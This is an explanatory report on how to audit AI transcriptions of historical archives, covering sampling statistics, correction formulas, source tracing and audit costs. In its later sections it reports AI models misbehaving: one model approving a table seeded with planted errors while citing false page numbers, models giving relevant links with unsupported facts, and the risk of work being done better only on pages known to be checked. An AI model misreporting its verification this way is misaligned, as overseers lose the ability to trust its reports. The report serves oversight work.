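Checking a few hundred randomly chosen items is enough to usefully estimate how often an AI transcription is wrong, however large the collection is, but not to find the errors. To find them, a person should check the passages most likely to be wrong, such as words that two models transcribe differently. An overseer needs both kinds of check and has to keep their results separate, because doubtful passages contain far more errors than the rest.

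### Finding errors and estimating how many there are

In Humphries's test, 28% of the words the models disagreed on were wrong. Using that figure as the error rate for the whole text would overestimate it about twentyfold. Correcting all those words also doesn't show how many errors remain in the words the models agreed on.

Checking only the transcriptions a model is least confident in can leave many errors. Pedersen, Holsbø and colleagues (2021) describe in *Lessons learned developing and using a machine learning model* how they used a model to transcribe 2.3 million handwritten occupation codes from Norway's 1950 census. The model gave each code a confidence score, and people checked the 3% of codes that scored below a threshold. The remaining codes were 97% accurate, which is what the team expected of a human transcriber. This used the checkers' time efficiently but left roughly 67,000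 wrong codes unchecked.

The team also learned not to rely on early test results. One model did well on a hand-labelled sample, but on the full census it assigned the common codes too often and over half of the rarer ones not often enough. The researchers noticed this by comparing how often each code appeared in the output and in the hand-labelled data. This check takes little effort, and other projects that extract categories could copy it. The researchers also set aside 3,000 random images for verification, but they made sure each one showed a three-digit code, so this set doesn't test how the model handles blank or invalid entries.

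Serrano, Civera and colleagues (2015) let the user choose how many errors to tolerate in the transcript of a handwritten text. Their software predicts the error rate in each block of words and estimates how much correction is needed to reach the target. An overseer would still want to check a random sample of the finished text to see whether the prediction was right.

### What a random sample can show

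An audit sample is a randomly chosen part of the output that a person checks against the source. Suppose the person checks 300 words and finds no errors. If a proportion $p$ of all words is wrong, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 1%. The person can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of items checked gives approximately the same limit.

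Finding a few errors gives a range instead of a limit:

| Items checked | Upper limit if none are wrong | Likely range if 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.2% to 2.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% to 1.8% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.7% to 1.4% |

Three errors in a sample of 300 words could come from a text with one error in every 500 words or one in every 35. A random sample of 300 words is about as informative for a collection of ten million words as for one of ten thousand.

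A small sample can easily miss rare errors. The three models in Humphries's test shared 33 errors in the 9,686 words on which they agreed, a rate of 0.34%. In a large collection with that rate, a 300-word sample would contain no errors about 36% of the time ($0.9966^{300} \approx 0.36$). An overseer would need to check about 880 words to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Estimating the rate to within a tenth of a percentage point would take about 13,000 words, more than the whole test contained. For text this accurate, estimating an upper limit on the error rate makes more sense than trying to measure the rate precisely.

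The sampled items should also match the intended use. If a historian needs dates, the overseer should sample 300 dates, because 300 random words from letters may include only a few dates.

### Errors that occur together

The ranges above assume that errors occur independently, but errors often cluster. *Automatic quality evaluation and (semi-) automatic improvement of OCR models* (2016) plots OCR software's confidence line by line through an early printed book. Confidence dropped at every page break and on pages 11 to 15, which contained italics that were rare in the software's training data. These are confidence scores, not counted errors, but a new clerk's handwriting or a water stain could easily produce a similar run of misread pages in a manuscript.

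Checking many words on one bad page mostly repeats the same information. Survey statisticians allow for this with the formula that reduced Kohli's nine models to about two independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of words checked, $m$ is the number checked on each page, and $\rho$ is the correlation between errors on the same page. If $\rho$ is 0.1, checking 50 words on each of six pages gives as much information as checking about 51 independent words, while checking five words on each of 60 pages gives as much as about 214. Spreading the sample also makes it more likely to include the worst pages. If 5% of pages are badly misread, a sample of six pages will miss all of them 74% of the time, and a sample of 60 pages will miss them all 5% of the time. But the checker has to open ten times as many images and get used to the handwriting each time.

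The margin of error should also reflect how errors cluster on pages. *Evaluating Cloud and Self-Hosted OCR Systems for Arabic, English, and French Documents* (2026) uses a *bootstrap* for this. Software draws whole pages at random from the checked set, allowing repeats, and calculates their average error rate. It repeats this 2,000 times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. If most errors are on a few pages, the average changes a lot with how often those pages are drawn, so the range is wide. But if the checked set includes none of the bad pages, every draw will have a low error rate and the range will be too narrow.

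A University of Greifswald project on court records tested a recognition model on single lines. The project took 600 pages at regular intervals from about 16,500 pages written between 1583 and 1627 (Heigl 2020, *Test samples*). Transkribus then chose 900 of the 16,747 lines on those pages at random, and staff transcribed them. Heigl advises using at least as many lines as pages so that every page has one. But if the lines were chosen purely at random, about a fifth of the pages would have had none. Drawing one line from each page and then adding more at random would avoid this.

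Rechtsprechung im Ostseeraum's *Compare Samples*, from the same project, gives a range of 2.9% to 4.7% for one sample and says the character error rate should fall within it for 95% of the material. The range more likely describes the average error rate. A 40-character line could not fall within it, because one error gives a rate of 2.5% and two give 5%. An overseer who applied the range to individual pages might badly underestimate how many have more than 5% of their characters wrong.

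### Sampling each part of a collection

The Greifswald project recommends several small samples, separated by period or writer, over one large one. According to Transkribus' *Character error rate and learning curve*, a model may perform worse on handwriting that was not in its training data. The METATR tests showed that language and document type also affect performance.

Dividing a collection into groups and drawing a random sample from each is called *stratifying*. Suppose a collection has 36,000 pages of English letters and 4,000 pages of Latin court rolls. A random sample of 300 pages would include only about 30 from the rolls, so the overseer takes 150 from each group instead. If 1% of the words are wrong in the letters and 20% in the rolls, the simple average is 10.5%. That is far too high for the collection, because letters make up nine tenths of it. The overall rate is

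$$0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 20\% = 2.9\%$$

A historian of the medieval courts should still see the 20%, so the overseer should report each group's rate as well as the total.

Rare cases also need a targeted sample. *A Practitioner's Guide to Using Large Language Models and Generative AI* (Ferrara, 2026) gives the example of a newspaper archive in which one page in a thousand reports a lynching. Software that never found one would still be 99.9% accurate. A random sample of 400 pages would probably contain no such report and so miss the problem. Ferrara recommends a random sample as a baseline and a second sample aimed at the harder cases. For the newspapers, the second sample could come from pages flagged by a broad search as possible reports.

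A person can also group words by whether the models agree on them, then check every word on which they disagree and a random sample of the rest. *Brno Mobile OCR Dataset* (2019), which uses printed pages, kept only the lines on which two OCR programs agreed, 42% of the total. Researchers checked 300 of these lines at random, about 16,000 characters, and estimated with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of characters were wrong. At that limit, about one line in 19 would contain an error.

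### Drawing the sample

Every page must have some chance of being chosen, and the overseer must know that chance. In *The Measurement Revolution?*, a guide for economists who use AI to turn documents into data, Dell and Rambachan (2026) warn against choosing texts by keyword. An overseer who checked only letters whose transcription contains "veto" would never check the presidential letter in which Gemini wrote "Votes". The overseer can check difficult pages more often, but must then weight the results to correct for it. A page with a one-in-ten chance of selection should count ten times as much as a page that was certain to be checked.

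The checker should draw the sample from a list of the page images, because a list of finished records leaves out any page or entry that the assistant skipped. If a chosen page is almost illegible, the checker shouldn't swap it for an easier one, because the collection contains pages like that too.

The output has to be final before the overseer draws the sample of pages to check. Ferrara points out that it is circular to choose a prompt or model by its score on a sample and then quote that score as its accuracy. The chosen prompt may have done well partly because it suited those pages, so some checked pages should play no part in the choice. A model run on a company's servers may return slightly different text the next time, and the company may change the model without notice. The overseer should save the output, audit the saved copy, and repeat the audit if anyone runs the model again.

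The assistant and the people running it also shouldn't be able to predict which pages will be checked. A contractor who knew might take extra care over those pages, perhaps without intending to deceive anyone, and the sample would overstate the accuracy of the rest. A project can prevent this by saving a dated copy of the output and then having a program choose pages using a number nobody could have known beforehand, such as the next lottery result. An assistant with access to the project's files should not be able to open the list of sampled pages or their human transcriptions.

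### Correcting a total with a checked sample

A historian may want to know what share of records has a certain trait, such as a mention of debt. The AI's answer will be wrong if it finds too many cases or too few. Dell and Rambachan treat this as a problem of missing data. The AI's answer exists for every record, while the human answer is missing for all but a random sample. The sample shows how far the AI's count is off, and the overseer can then correct the total:

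$$\text{corrected share} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all records}} a_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{sample}} (h_i - a_i)$$

Here $a_i$ is 1 if the AI finds the trait in record $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, $h_i$ is defined the same way for the human reader, $N$ is the number of records and $n$ is the sample size.

Suppose the AI finds the trait in 12% of all records, and a person reads a random 400 of them:

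| | Person finds the trait | Person does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI finds the trait | 38 | 12 | 50 |
| AI does not | 2 | 348 | 350 |
| Total | 40 | 360 | 400 |

The AI reported ten cases too many in 400 records, or 2.5 percentage points, so the corrected share is 12% − 2.5% = 9.5%.

The correction has a sampling error, because another 400 records would have given a slightly different result. The difference between human and AI is −1 in 12 records, +1 in two, and 0 in the other 386. The standard error is therefore

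$$\sqrt{\frac{14/400 - 0.025^2}{400}} \approx 0.009$$

or about 0.9 percentage points. Using only the person's 40 cases would give an estimate of 10% with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9/400} = 0.015$, or 1.5 points. The 95% range is about 7.7% to 11.3% with the AI's help and 7.1% to 12.9% without it. A person working alone would have to read about 1,050 records to get the same precision.

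The improvement comes from knowing how typical the sample is. The AI found the trait in 12.5% of the sampled records but 12% of all records, so the sample probably contained slightly too many records with the trait. Dell and Rambachan's lecture slides, *Measurement with Validation Samples* (2026), also present the formula as an adjustment to the human figure. Here, that gives 10% + (12% − 12.5%) = 9.5%.

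The correction works on average even if the AI is inaccurate, but an inaccurate AI makes the result less precise. If the AI had made 30 errors in each direction in the 400 records, the standard error would have been 1.9 points, worse than ignoring the AI. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that avoids this by weighting the AI's answers, usually between 0 and 1. A weight of 0 uses only the human sample, and a weight of 1 gives the formula above. In the 400-record example, the best weight is about 0.75, which gives a share of 9.6% and a standard error of 0.8 points.

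Dell and Rambachan say that a couple of hundred good human answers are often enough for a yes-or-no question when the AI is reasonably accurate. A very rare trait needs more answers, or a sample that favours likely cases.

The correction changes only the total, not the individual records. In the example, 12 of the AI's 50 cases were false, so about a quarter of the records marked as mentioning debt would still be wrong. A historian can quote the 9.5% but can't rely on any one of those records without checking the image.

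### Comparing periods or groups

Even when the overall share is correct, the trend over time can be wrong. Suppose 10% of letters mention debt in every decade, but the AI reports 16% for the earliest decades because it misreads the older handwriting. A historian would see a decline that never happened, and correcting the overall share would not remove it because the error varies by decade.

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, correct such comparisons in a similar way. They first use the AI's labels to estimate how a trait varies with date or another factor. Then they use the checked sample to estimate how the AI's error varies with the same factor, and subtract the second estimate from the first.

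They tested this on descriptions of bills in the US Congress, which trained people had already sorted by subject. In each of 1,000 repetitions, they drew 5,000 bills at random and revealed the human labels for 250. They used four GPT models with various prompts to label the bills, then estimated how subjects varied with factors such as the sponsor's party. Most of the uncorrected estimates were substantially biased. The corrected estimates were close to the answer from all the human labels, and their 95% ranges contained that answer about 95% of the time. They were also more precise than estimates from the 250 human labels alone. Results were similar with only 125 labels.

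These were short typed texts with no handwriting to misread. But the correction compares final answers, so it doesn't matter whether an error came from reading or classification. An archival project would need enough checked records for each hand or period being compared.

### When the human check is wrong

All of this assumes the human answers are correct. Dell and Rambachan warn that checked data can't correct an AI's errors when the errors in both are unrestricted. Even random mistakes can cause bias when a trait is uncommon. Suppose the reader in the 400-record example gives the wrong answer for 1% of records. On average, the reader would wrongly find the trait in 3.6 of the 360 records without it and miss it in 0.4 of the 40 with it. The corrected share would then be 0.8 percentage points too high, almost as much as the standard error. A larger sample would reduce the standard error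 but not this bias.

Dell and Rambachan therefore recommend a modest sample that the researcher supervises closely rather than a large one of lower quality. For handwriting, that could mean having two people independently transcribe each sampled record without seeing the AI's version. If money is short, 200 records read this way may be more useful than 400 read once.

A checker who overlooks errors also makes a transcription seem too accurate. Gadrich and Katriel note that an overseer who knows the checker's detection rate can allow for this. If a checker catches 70% of errors, finding none in 300 words puts the error rate below about 1.4%, compared with below 1% for a perfect checker. Planting known errors in the text is one way to measure the detection rate.

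Other methods use several imperfect readers. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) describes a 1979 model that estimates the true answers and each reader's reliability together, which separates a reader's consistent bias from random mistakes. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) corrects AI-based estimates with several human answers per item, any of which may be wrong, and *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) deals with the same problem. All of these methods need an assumption about how people's mistakes are related, which can fail when people make the same errors.

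### When nobody can draw a random sample

Sometimes the checked sample comes from a different collection. Dell and Rambachan set out two assumptions that would let an overseer use it. Suppose the 400 records came from one archive, and the AI finds the trait in 24% of records at another archive, where nobody can check a sample.

The overseer could assume *outcome stability*, which means that a "yes" or "no" from the AI is equally trustworthy in both places. In the first archive, 76% of its "yes" answers were right (38 of 50), and 0.6% of its "no" answers were wrong (2 of 350). The share in the second archive would then be

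$$0.24 \times 0.76 + 0.76 \times 0.006 \approx 18.7\%$$

The alternative is *measurement stability*, which means that the AI misreads real cases and other records at the same rates in both places. It found 95% of real cases (38 of 40) and raised false alarms on 3.3% of other records (12 of 360). The true share $\theta$ then satisfies

$$0.24 = 0.95\,\theta + 0.033\,(1-\theta)$$

which gives about 22.5%. The same checked sample leads to answers almost four points apart. Measurement stability seems the better choice if the trait is simply more common in the second archive and the documents look alike. It would fail if the scans were worse, the hands were different or the company had updated the model.

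Another idea is to use several models and no human answers. If three models each answer yes or no, there are eight possible patterns of answers, and their frequencies supply seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns, namely the true share of real cases and each model's rates of finding real cases and raising false alarms. The overseer could solve for all seven if the models' errors were independent among records with the same true answer.

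The errors usually aren't independent. Dell and Rambachan (2026) tested this in *Measurement Without Random Validation Samples*, using different prompts with the same model on congressional bills and on speeches about immigration. The departure from independence was three to six times the level needed to reject it statistically for the bills, and eight to 20 times for the speeches. Errors were also correlated between models. On handwriting, the method would tend to count a date as correct when all three models had misread it.

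Dell and Rambachan describe a more cautious approach by Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, which replaces the assumption that models err independently with a limit on how often they err together. Researchers set the limit using tests with known answers, and the result is a range instead of a single figure. They can also report how strongly correlated the errors would have to be to overturn the conclusion. For an archive, the limit could come from a few carefully transcribed pages in similar handwriting, though the range may be too wide to be useful.

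Ferrara suggests repeating the analysis with different prompts and models, and regards a stable result as a good sign. Dell and Rambachan consider such agreement weaker evidence than it appears, and the shared errors on handwriting support their view. Ferrara also describes a test that removes the words indicating a trait and runs the model again. If the model still finds debt in letters after every mention of debt has been removed, it must be guessing from context. The test can reveal such guesses, but not whether the model misread a word.

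Researchers disagree about whether an overseer needs any of these substitutes, partly because they disagree about how hard it is to get checked data. Christensen and Hansen (2026) say in *Performing Valid Inference with AI/ML-Generated Covariates* that existing corrections require extensive checked data, which economists typically don't have. They offer methods and a software package, ValidMLInference, for regressions that use AI-generated variables without such data. Ludwig and colleagues got good results with 125 checked bills, and they find it hard to defend skipping the check when a trustworthy way of measuring exists.

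For most archives, Ludwig and colleagues have the stronger case. Dell and Rambachan distinguish between questions a person can answer from the document itself and those that need outside information, such as a household survey to check a poverty estimate made from satellite images. What a letter says is usually on the page, so an overseer who has the images and someone able to read the handwriting can check a random sample. Checking a few hundred records takes little work compared with building a database of 150,000. The substitutes for this check are for collections where nobody available can read the script, or where the archive won't let anyone see the pages.

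## How can a claim be traced back to the page and tested?

A perfect transcription can still lead to a false claim, because an assistant may attach the right words to the wrong person, date or place. To test a claim, an overseer needs the exact words behind it, their position on the page and every inference the assistant drew from them. A claim that something is absent from an archive needs a different test, because no page can be cited for it. An AI model can help check claims, but its approval means little until someone has shown that it catches deliberately planted errors.

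### Right words, wrong claim

*AI Historian* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models date events in the *Shiji*, a history of early China. The models worked from modern Chinese translations, so the test did not involve reading handwriting. Dating the events was still difficult because the *Shiji* spreads the same events over chapters about different people, leaves many dates incomplete and sometimes jumps back in time. When the researchers simply asked a model to date 244 sentences, its date ranges overlapped the correct ones by only 17.1%. A system that did the work in stages reached 86.2%, and people working without AI reached 81.3%.

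The score is the number of months that both date ranges include, divided by the number that at least one includes. If the correct range is April to September and the model gives January to June, they share three of nine months, so the score is 33%. The staged system beat plain prompting with all five models tested, so a better model was not enough by itself.

A correct date can also be attached to the wrong event. Vieira-Vieira, Schneider Chernov and colleagues (2026), in *From archive to resource*, found many wrong dates for the start of dosing in the drug company Bayer's database of animal studies. They think older systems had mixed up the start of the experiment with the start of exposure to the drug. A similar mistake is possible with the American Medical Directory. Its licence year is the year a doctor obtained a licence in the state of the current listing, so a doctor who moved to another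 state has a new year in the next edition. An assistant that took this year as the start of a career would mistake experienced doctors who had moved for new ones.

Quotations can mislead too. In *HistoRAG*, Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann (2026) had several models summarise 65 readers' letters about computers and automation in the West German magazine *Der Spiegel*. More than one summary dated a shift in mood to 1964, citing a letter that accused the magazine of practically creating a panic. When the researchers checked the letter, they found a reader complaining that the magazine had contradicted itself. The quotation was genuine, but one complaint about a magazine is weak evidence that the public mood had changed.

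People also overstate their sources when they summarise them. For the chatbot Lighthouse, Aydin and colleagues asked three history graduate students whether the journalist John McCray had needed to organise South Carolina's Progressive Democratic Party. One answered "Not necessary, but effective." The scholar who combined the three answers wrote that organising the party was essential to increasing Black political participation, without mentioning that the students disagreed.

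### One heading, many misplaced doctors

One misread town heading in the American Medical Directory misplaces every doctor listed under it. If software misses the heading for Chetopa, Kansas, it will assign Chetopa's doctors to the town listed before it. Dahl and colleagues point out that the heading may be in a different column from a doctor's entry, or even on a different page.

Such a mistake hardly affects the character error rate (CER). The 1921 pages that Dahl and colleagues compared have about 120 entries each, so on a page that lists a single large town, one lost line could misplace every doctor. Their Gemini workflow agreed with the typists less often on towns than on birth years.

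The directory offers two ways to catch these errors. It may print the number of doctors listed in a town under the town's name, and software can compare that count with the number of doctors it assigned to the town. A missed heading would leave one town with too many doctors and another with none. Dahl and colleagues mention an earlier project on the 1918 edition that compared its output with the printed counts for the largest cities. The directory also lists towns alphabetically within each state, so a heading out of order may be an error. Neither check would catch a small misspelling of a town's name.

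A person auditing random entries should therefore also check the heading that gives each entry's town, even if it is on an earlier page. Checking the headings directly is more efficient, since one check can confirm the town of everyone listed below.

### What to record with each claim

Suppose again that a line of the presidential letter reads "the late Vetos have greatly alarmed Congress". If an assistant bases a claim on this line, its record could look like this (the details are invented):

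| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | In 1850 the writer reported that recent presidential vetoes had alarmed Congress |
| Archive reference | Collection, box, folder and leaf, in the form the archive uses |
| Image and region | Scan 12, lines 8 and 9 |
| Exact words | "the late Vetos have greatly alarmed Congress" |
| Doubt about the reading | "Vetos" might be "Votes" |
| Inferences | "Late" means recent; the vetoes were the president's; the undated letter is from 1850 because it mentions an event of that year |
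| Origin | The model that read the page, the date, and any later corrections |

If a claim records the region of the page it came from, a checker can go straight to the relevant lines instead of reading the whole page. *Quid est VERITAS?* (Bassanini, Biancardi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records these regions and tests it on a printed edition of a Renaissance chronicle. Its example format requires every piece of text to have the coordinates of a box around it on the page. A claim about a doctor's town would need two boxes, one around the doctor's entry and one around the heading.

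If the assistant quotes the source's exact words, software can search the transcription for them and reject any quotation that isn't there. This catches invented quotations but not misreadings, so someone still has to look at the image of the page.

When a system records each inference separately, a reviewer can reject one without discarding the rest. For each date, Lu and colleagues' system keeps the source sentence, the original expression, the fuller date worked out from context and the final range. It carries a date from one chapter to another only after a separate step has judged that both describe the same event. The system scored 71.2% on these cross-chapter cases, compared with 67.1% for people, and 100% on the others. A reviewer with little time should probably start with claims that join two documents.

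In the Tsiolkovsky archive, square brackets around a date mean that an archivist inferred it from the file's contents. *A machine-readable catalogue of the Tsiolkovsky papers* flags these inferred dates in a separate column, for 155 of its 1,969 dated files. An assistant that dropped the brackets would present an estimate as a fact. The archive's numbering can also mislead. The "second variant" of one work is dated 1 September 1920, seven weeks before the "first". The numbers reflect how archivists arranged the files, so they can't show which version Tsiolkovsky wrote first.

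The record should also keep each value as it was before any cleaning. Dahl and colleagues store both workflows' readings of each field and the rule that chose between them. Google has since shut down the Gemini version they used, so nobody can rerun that step to find out where a value came from.

Bayer and another drug company, Roche, tried a similar record on typed study reports. Their systems returned each value with the supporting text, page number and section name. According to Vieira-Vieira and colleagues, reviewers could then tell whether the model had looked in the wrong place or misunderstood the right passage. These errors need different fixes. If the model never received the title page, for example, better instructions for reading it won't help.

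Supporting text does not guarantee a correct answer. Bayer instructed its model to return nothing when it could not determine a value. Many reports did not mention the method of anaesthesia, and only 32.5% of the values the model returned for that field matched the reference, even counting partial matches.

### References that look right

An assistant can also derive a false archive reference from a link that works. On the Tsiolkovsky archive's website, a file's address contains what look like an inventory number and a file number. Beskorovainyi found that the server ignores the inventory number, so two addresses with different inventory numbers can open the same file. The apparent file number is a running count across the whole archive. It can differ from the real file number because files such as 145a take up a place in the count. For example, number 300 opens file 297.

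The real reference appears only in the file paths of the scanned images. A catalogue based on the obvious reading of the addresses would place all 2,019 files in inventory 1, which holds 568, so at least 1,451 references would be wrong. A checker who followed the links would not notice the errors, because every link would open the intended document, but a historian who ordered a file by its reference could receive a different one. An overseer can check a sample of references against the archive's own catalogue or the scanned file covers. The sample should include files from late in the sequence, where the count has had more chances to go wrong.

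Page numbers cause similar trouble. Hufe and colleagues warn their AI co-historian, Chronos, that a scan's number in the folder differs from the page number printed on it. If a book has twelve unnumbered pages at the front, scan 40 shows page 28.

Systems with several agents can also mix up their sources. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) gives instructions for people tracing mistakes in AI research reports to the agent that made them. Several research agents each write a note with its own numbered list of sources, and the report's writer draws on all the notes. The instructions warn people not to confuse the numbering in one note with that in another, a mistake the software could easily make too. Giving every source one permanent identifier at the start would avoid this.

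### How four systems link answers to sources

Lighthouse, Chronos, AI Historian and HistoRAG all connect output to sources, but their evaluations measured different things:

| System and material | Link to the source | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse, civil-rights papers | Expert-approved answers have citations; answers from the specially trained model have none | Similarity to reference answers on 50 factual and 10 interpretive questions | The version using approved answers came closest on the factual questions |
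| Chronos, printed registers, directories and newspapers | Each row has a page identifier, and a viewer shows the scan | Whether it found the right entries (F1 score) | 0.996 for patent registers, 0.991 for directories, 0.696 for newspapers |
| AI Historian, translated chronicles | Each date leads back to a source sentence | Overlap with the correct date ranges | 86.2%, against 81.3% for people |
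| HistoRAG, 102,189 magazine articles | Each passage has a title, date, issue number and link | Which passages a search finds | Search terms from the 1970s found nothing from the 1950s |

None of these results shows how often a citation supports the claim attached to it. Lighthouse's approved answers did well partly because the developers had trained that version on the same set of questions. Aydin and colleagues also had little control over which sources their experts used, so an approved answer may go beyond the documents in the archive. A high Chronos score means that the system found the entries on a page. This is useful for building a database, but it is weak evidence that a conclusion drawn from the database is correct.

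Researchers have tested citations more directly for agents that search the web. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes sources that don't exist from real sources that don't support the claim. It cites a 2025 benchmark in which the cited page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. At those rates, a report with 50 citations would contain between three and eleven that don't support their claims.

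*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models and found that they consistently gave working links to relevant pages but were weakest at reporting facts that matched those pages. When the models searched more, their factual accuracy fell while their links stayed as good. An overseer who opens the links without checking the facts against the pages would miss the decline. These tests used web pages. An agent working from old handwriting could make the same mistakes and also misread the source.

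### Claims that something is absent

An assistant might report that no letter in a collection mentions a certain person. This claim depends entirely on the search, which can miss a letter that mentions them.

The assistant may never have received the page. The Tsiolkovsky server returned an error for about a third of requests, then usually delivered the same page on the next attempt. A program that requested each of the 51,008 scans only once would have missed about 17,000. Scans above roughly 800 kilobytes failed every time until Beskorovainyi downloaded them in pieces. A program that treated an error as a sign that the page did not exist would have silently left out the largest images. Software can also discard pages it has received. Dahl and colleagues' Gemini workflow skipped any page on which it found neither a town nor a doctor, and they acknowledge that this could exclude a page that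 does contain entries.

The transcription may be too poor to search. If a model reads a name correctly only 37% of the time, about the rate estimated for words in Tsiolkovsky's manuscripts, a search for a name that appears once will miss it 63% of the time. A model can also miss text because of the page layout. Chronos had a character error rate of only 1.8% on the newspaper items it found, but it missed 201 of 506 articles and headlines, so failing to find an event in its output is not good evidence that the newspaper never reported it.

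The search may use the wrong words for the period. In the 1950s, *Der Spiegel* called a computer an *Elektronenhirn*, or electronic brain. When Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann searched with terms from the 1970s, such as *Computer* and *EDV*, none of the 50 closest passages came from the 1950s. Combining terms from all three decades helped, but only 4.2% of the results came from 1950 to 1954, although those years account for 10.9% of the collection. HistoRAG can correct this imbalance by retrieving the same number of passages from each five-year period.

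The search method also affects which sources are found. A keyword search for computer terms found 163 readers' letters, and a semantic search, which looks for similar meanings, found 134. Only 21 letters appeared in both. A model rated 42 of the letters from the semantic search as clearly relevant, and the keyword search had found only 16 of those. Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann caution that this is not a fair comparison of the methods, partly because one searched whole articles and the other searched short passages. But it does show that an empty keyword search would be poor evidence that nobody wrote about a subject.

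Even a relevance filter can remove the evidence. Four models ranked 30 letters in nearly the same order but used the scoring scale very differently, so keeping only letters that scored at least 7 out of 10 would have produced quite different sets depending on the model.

An overseer can measure all these losses together by searching for passages known to be in the archive. To test a claim that a person doesn't appear in the archive, someone could read a random set of page images and note every personal name on them. The assistant then searches for each name exactly as it searched for the missing one. The names must come from reading the pages, because a sample found by searching would leave out the names the search misses. They should also resemble the missing name, since a search may find "Smith" much more reliably than "Elryngton".

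If the search finds a share $r$ of the known passages, and the archive contains $m$ passages about the missing person, the chance that it finds none of them is

$$(1-r)^m$$

| Share of known passages found | Chance of missing the only mention | Chance of missing all three mentions |
|---|---|---|
| 37% | 63% | 25% |
| 80% | 20% | 0.8% |
| 95% | 5% | 0.01% |

So if a search that finds 80% of known names finds no match, that is good evidence against several mentions but fairly weak evidence against a single one. The search could easily miss three mentions if they are all in the same bad handwriting, so the chance of missing all three would be higher than in the table.

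The assistant should report how it searched along with the result. For example, it could write, "A search of 9,400 of the 10,000 letters found no mention of Elryngton, and the same search found 80% of names known to be there." A reader can then judge how likely the search was to miss the name, whereas "No letter mentions Elryngton" claims more than the search showed. Even then, the person may have appeared in letters that have not survived.

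### Can one AI check another's claims?

A second model could compare each claim with its source far more cheaply than a person. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet in autumn 2024 to check a table of facts and excerpts against its sources. One of the researchers had filled in the table from ten published documents about health and planning policy. The model classed the table as accurate and suggested minor changes.

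The researchers then put deliberate errors into the table and asked the model again, telling it to compare the table carefully with the documents. The model caught 2 of 39 errors.

| Planted error | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Wrong publication dates for ten documents | Caught one and approved nine |
| Wrong type of policy objective for seven documents | Approved all seven |
| Text moved to the wrong column or the wrong document, affecting 40 cells | Caught none, and cited page numbers for the misplaced text |
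| Unrelated sentences inserted in four cells | Caught one, and cited false page numbers for two of the others |

In the test, the model gave nearly the same approval to a table full of mistakes as it had given to the original table. Its approval of the original, which had looked like a second opinion, was therefore almost no evidence that the table was correct. The page numbers made the approval more misleading by suggesting that the model had found each passage.

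The result is weak evidence of how well the best current models would do, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now old and the researchers gave it five documents at a time, with long instructions that they had deliberately not refined. A recent model checking one claim against one page would probably catch many more errors. Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann also found that models asked to assess several passages in one request ranked them against each other instead of applying the stated criteria, which is another reason to separate the tasks.

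More recent studies often use a model as a judge, but for an easier task. Vieira-Vieira and colleagues used a model to grade extracted values against answers that people had already prepared. Someone overseeing work on an unread archive has no such answers, so the checking model would have to work from the page image. It should also be a different model from the one that read the page.

Planted errors can show whether a particular checker works on a particular archive. Suppose an overseer plants 40 errors among several hundred claims and the checker catches 30, or 75%. It also flags 12 other claims that a person confirms are wrong. If the checker catches real errors at the same rate, the claims originally contained about

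$$\frac{12}{0.75} = 16$$

real errors, so about four remain. With only 40 planted errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 87%, which would leave between two and eight.

This estimate is only reliable if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. An obvious error, such as a date of 2850 in a Victorian letter, would make a checker seem more reliable than it is. Better choices are a year from elsewhere in the same letter, the town written above the correct one, or an accurate quotation with the wrong page number. Real mistakes are better still, and a project can reuse them by putting back errors that people have already corrected. The overseer should calculate a separate detection rate for each kind of error, since a checker that catches wrong dates may miss wrong towns.

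False alarms also matter, because a checker that rejected every claim would catch every planted error. When Claude reviewed the original table, it suggested 15 corrections to citation details and 38 additions to the findings. Stewart-Evans and colleagues judged only 4 of the corrections and 8 of the additions to be potentially useful, and someone had to read all 53 suggestions to find those 12.

The same test works for human checkers. They can know that some batches contain planted errors, as long as they don't know which batches or how many errors. An AI checker must not have access to the list of planted errors or to an earlier version of the file. The overseer should plant the errors in a copy of the data, so that none can end up in the published version.

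## What would an audit of a large collection involve, and what would it cost?

A thorough audit of 10,000 pages of legible English handwriting might take 190 to 430 hours. In that time, people could settle the places where AI models give different readings, check a random sample, and verify every passage behind a published claim. Full editorial proofreading of the same pages would take one person more than ten years. The AI companies' charges are a small part of the audit's cost, and most of the rest is labor by people who can read the handwriting.

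### What the published costs leave out

Dahl and colleagues paid a company €14.70 a page to double-key the American Medical Directory, a printed source. The 2,242 pages cost about €33,000. They estimate that Azure and Gemini charged about €75 to read both volumes, or €0.03 a page. That estimate leaves out engineering, review, model development, coding agents and the team's own computers.

The omitted work could easily cost more than the processing. If a researcher earning €5,000 a month spent one month building the workflow, and someone earning €30 an hour spent one minute looking at each page, the machine version would cost about €2.76 a page. That would make it about five times cheaper than typing, rather than 440 times. A larger collection would spread the €5,000 over more pages, but looking at each page would still cost €0.50.

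The price of typing a directory page is also hard to apply to letters. A directory page holds more than 120 entries, so €14.70 a page is about 12 cents an entry. A page of a letter has far fewer words, but each word takes longer to read.

The $39 figure for the Tsiolkovsky papers is similarly incomplete. It covers one overnight run on 41,212 scans, after an earlier system had already read the other 9,796. It doesn't include the work of writing the download software, comparing models, replacing the faulty page classifier or checking the result.

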